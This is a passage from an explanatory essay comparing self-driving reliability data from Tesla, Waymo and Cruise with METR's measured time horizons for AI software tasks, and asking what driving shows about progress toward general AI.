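The result is noisy because the drivers are volunteers, who may switch the software on only where they expect it to work well, and because some disengagements aren't caused by mistakes. Failures probably also cluster at difficult junctions instead of occurring at a constant rate. Karpathy recalled that his team at Tesla gained two or three nines of reliability in about five years, which would mean between 1.3 and 2 doublings a year, two to three times METR's figure. METR also thought that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo didn't publish the data METR needed.

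The choice of what counts as a failure matters even more. Applying METR's formula and its city speed to Waymo's more recent figures gives these horizons:

| What counts as a failure | Average distance between failures | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A stop for remote help, in California | 206 miles | About 5 hours |
| A crash with any injury | About 1.5 million miles | Nearly 4 years |
| A crash with a serious injury or death | About 90 million miles | More than 200 years |

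None of these is comparable to a software horizon. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because the problems don't depend on each other. Driving is similar, since what a car does at one junction has little effect on what it has to do at another an hour later. A longer driving horizon mostly means the car makes fewer mistakes at the same job, while a longer software horizon means the model can do harder jobs. So the gap between 0.6 doublings a year for driving and two or more for software doesn't show that driving is several times as hard to improve.

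Software horizons have continued to grow quickly. METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Designing a good test may be one of the skills harder than driving.

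The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier set of tasks, only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives one model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But some doublings are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

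### Cause, sample or test

People use driving as evidence about general AI in three different ways, and the data support them to different degrees.

In METR's comparison, models that don't drive made rapid progress in science, mathematics and programming while Tesla's software improved slowly. This is evidence against some people's view that general AI depends on progress in driving. Delays in self-driving cars set back Musk's plan to go from cars to humanoids, but they needn't delay general AI that comes from text and images.

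Driving can also serve as an example of how long automation takes to get from a demonstration to everyday service, and the data support this use best. Karpathy's faultless test ride came six years before Waymo's public service in Phoenix, and after another six years the service is still limited to parts of some cities. The delay is much longer if it is counted from 1987, when Brooks heard the engineer Ernst Dickmanns announce that a vehicle had driven itself along a German autobahn at 90 kilometres per hour.

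Kokotajlo defined success for driverless taxis as a million rides a day with nobody ready to take over. Waymo's half a million rides a week is about 7 per cent of that. Deployment trends can also break suddenly. One of Kokotajlo's readers extrapolated Cruise's growth to nearly a trillion total miles by the end of 2027, which for a while persuaded Kokotajlo that driverless taxis were easier than he had thought. Cruise's driverless cars stopped running within months.

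Software has a similar gap between tests and real work, but it may take less time to close. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures for work inside AI companies, at 80 per cent success. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Closing a 33-fold gap would take about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate, whereas six years passed between Karpathy's ride and the Phoenix service. Naam also found that the gap was growing, so closing it may take longer than 18 months. For work in which a mistake can kill someone, the history of cars is probably the better guide, and Marcus expected medicine to follow the same course.

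Finally, Brooks saw driving as a test that a general AI should pass. Whether the test is fair depends on how general AI is defined. Kokotajlo defined it as a replacement for a remote worker, who doesn't have to drive. If general AI must include physical skills, failing the test would be strong evidence that a system isn't general. Passing would be much weaker evidence that it is, because a narrow system may also do well in its own domain. METR's comparison, for example, cites the suggestion that chess programs have time horizons of years.

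The existing data are hardly relevant to this test, because Tesla's and Waymo's fleets run software that their engineers trained to drive. A better version would give a leading general model control of a car in a simulator, with enough computing power to react in time and about as many hours of practice as a human learner gets. Researchers could then measure how often it crashed on roads it had never seen.
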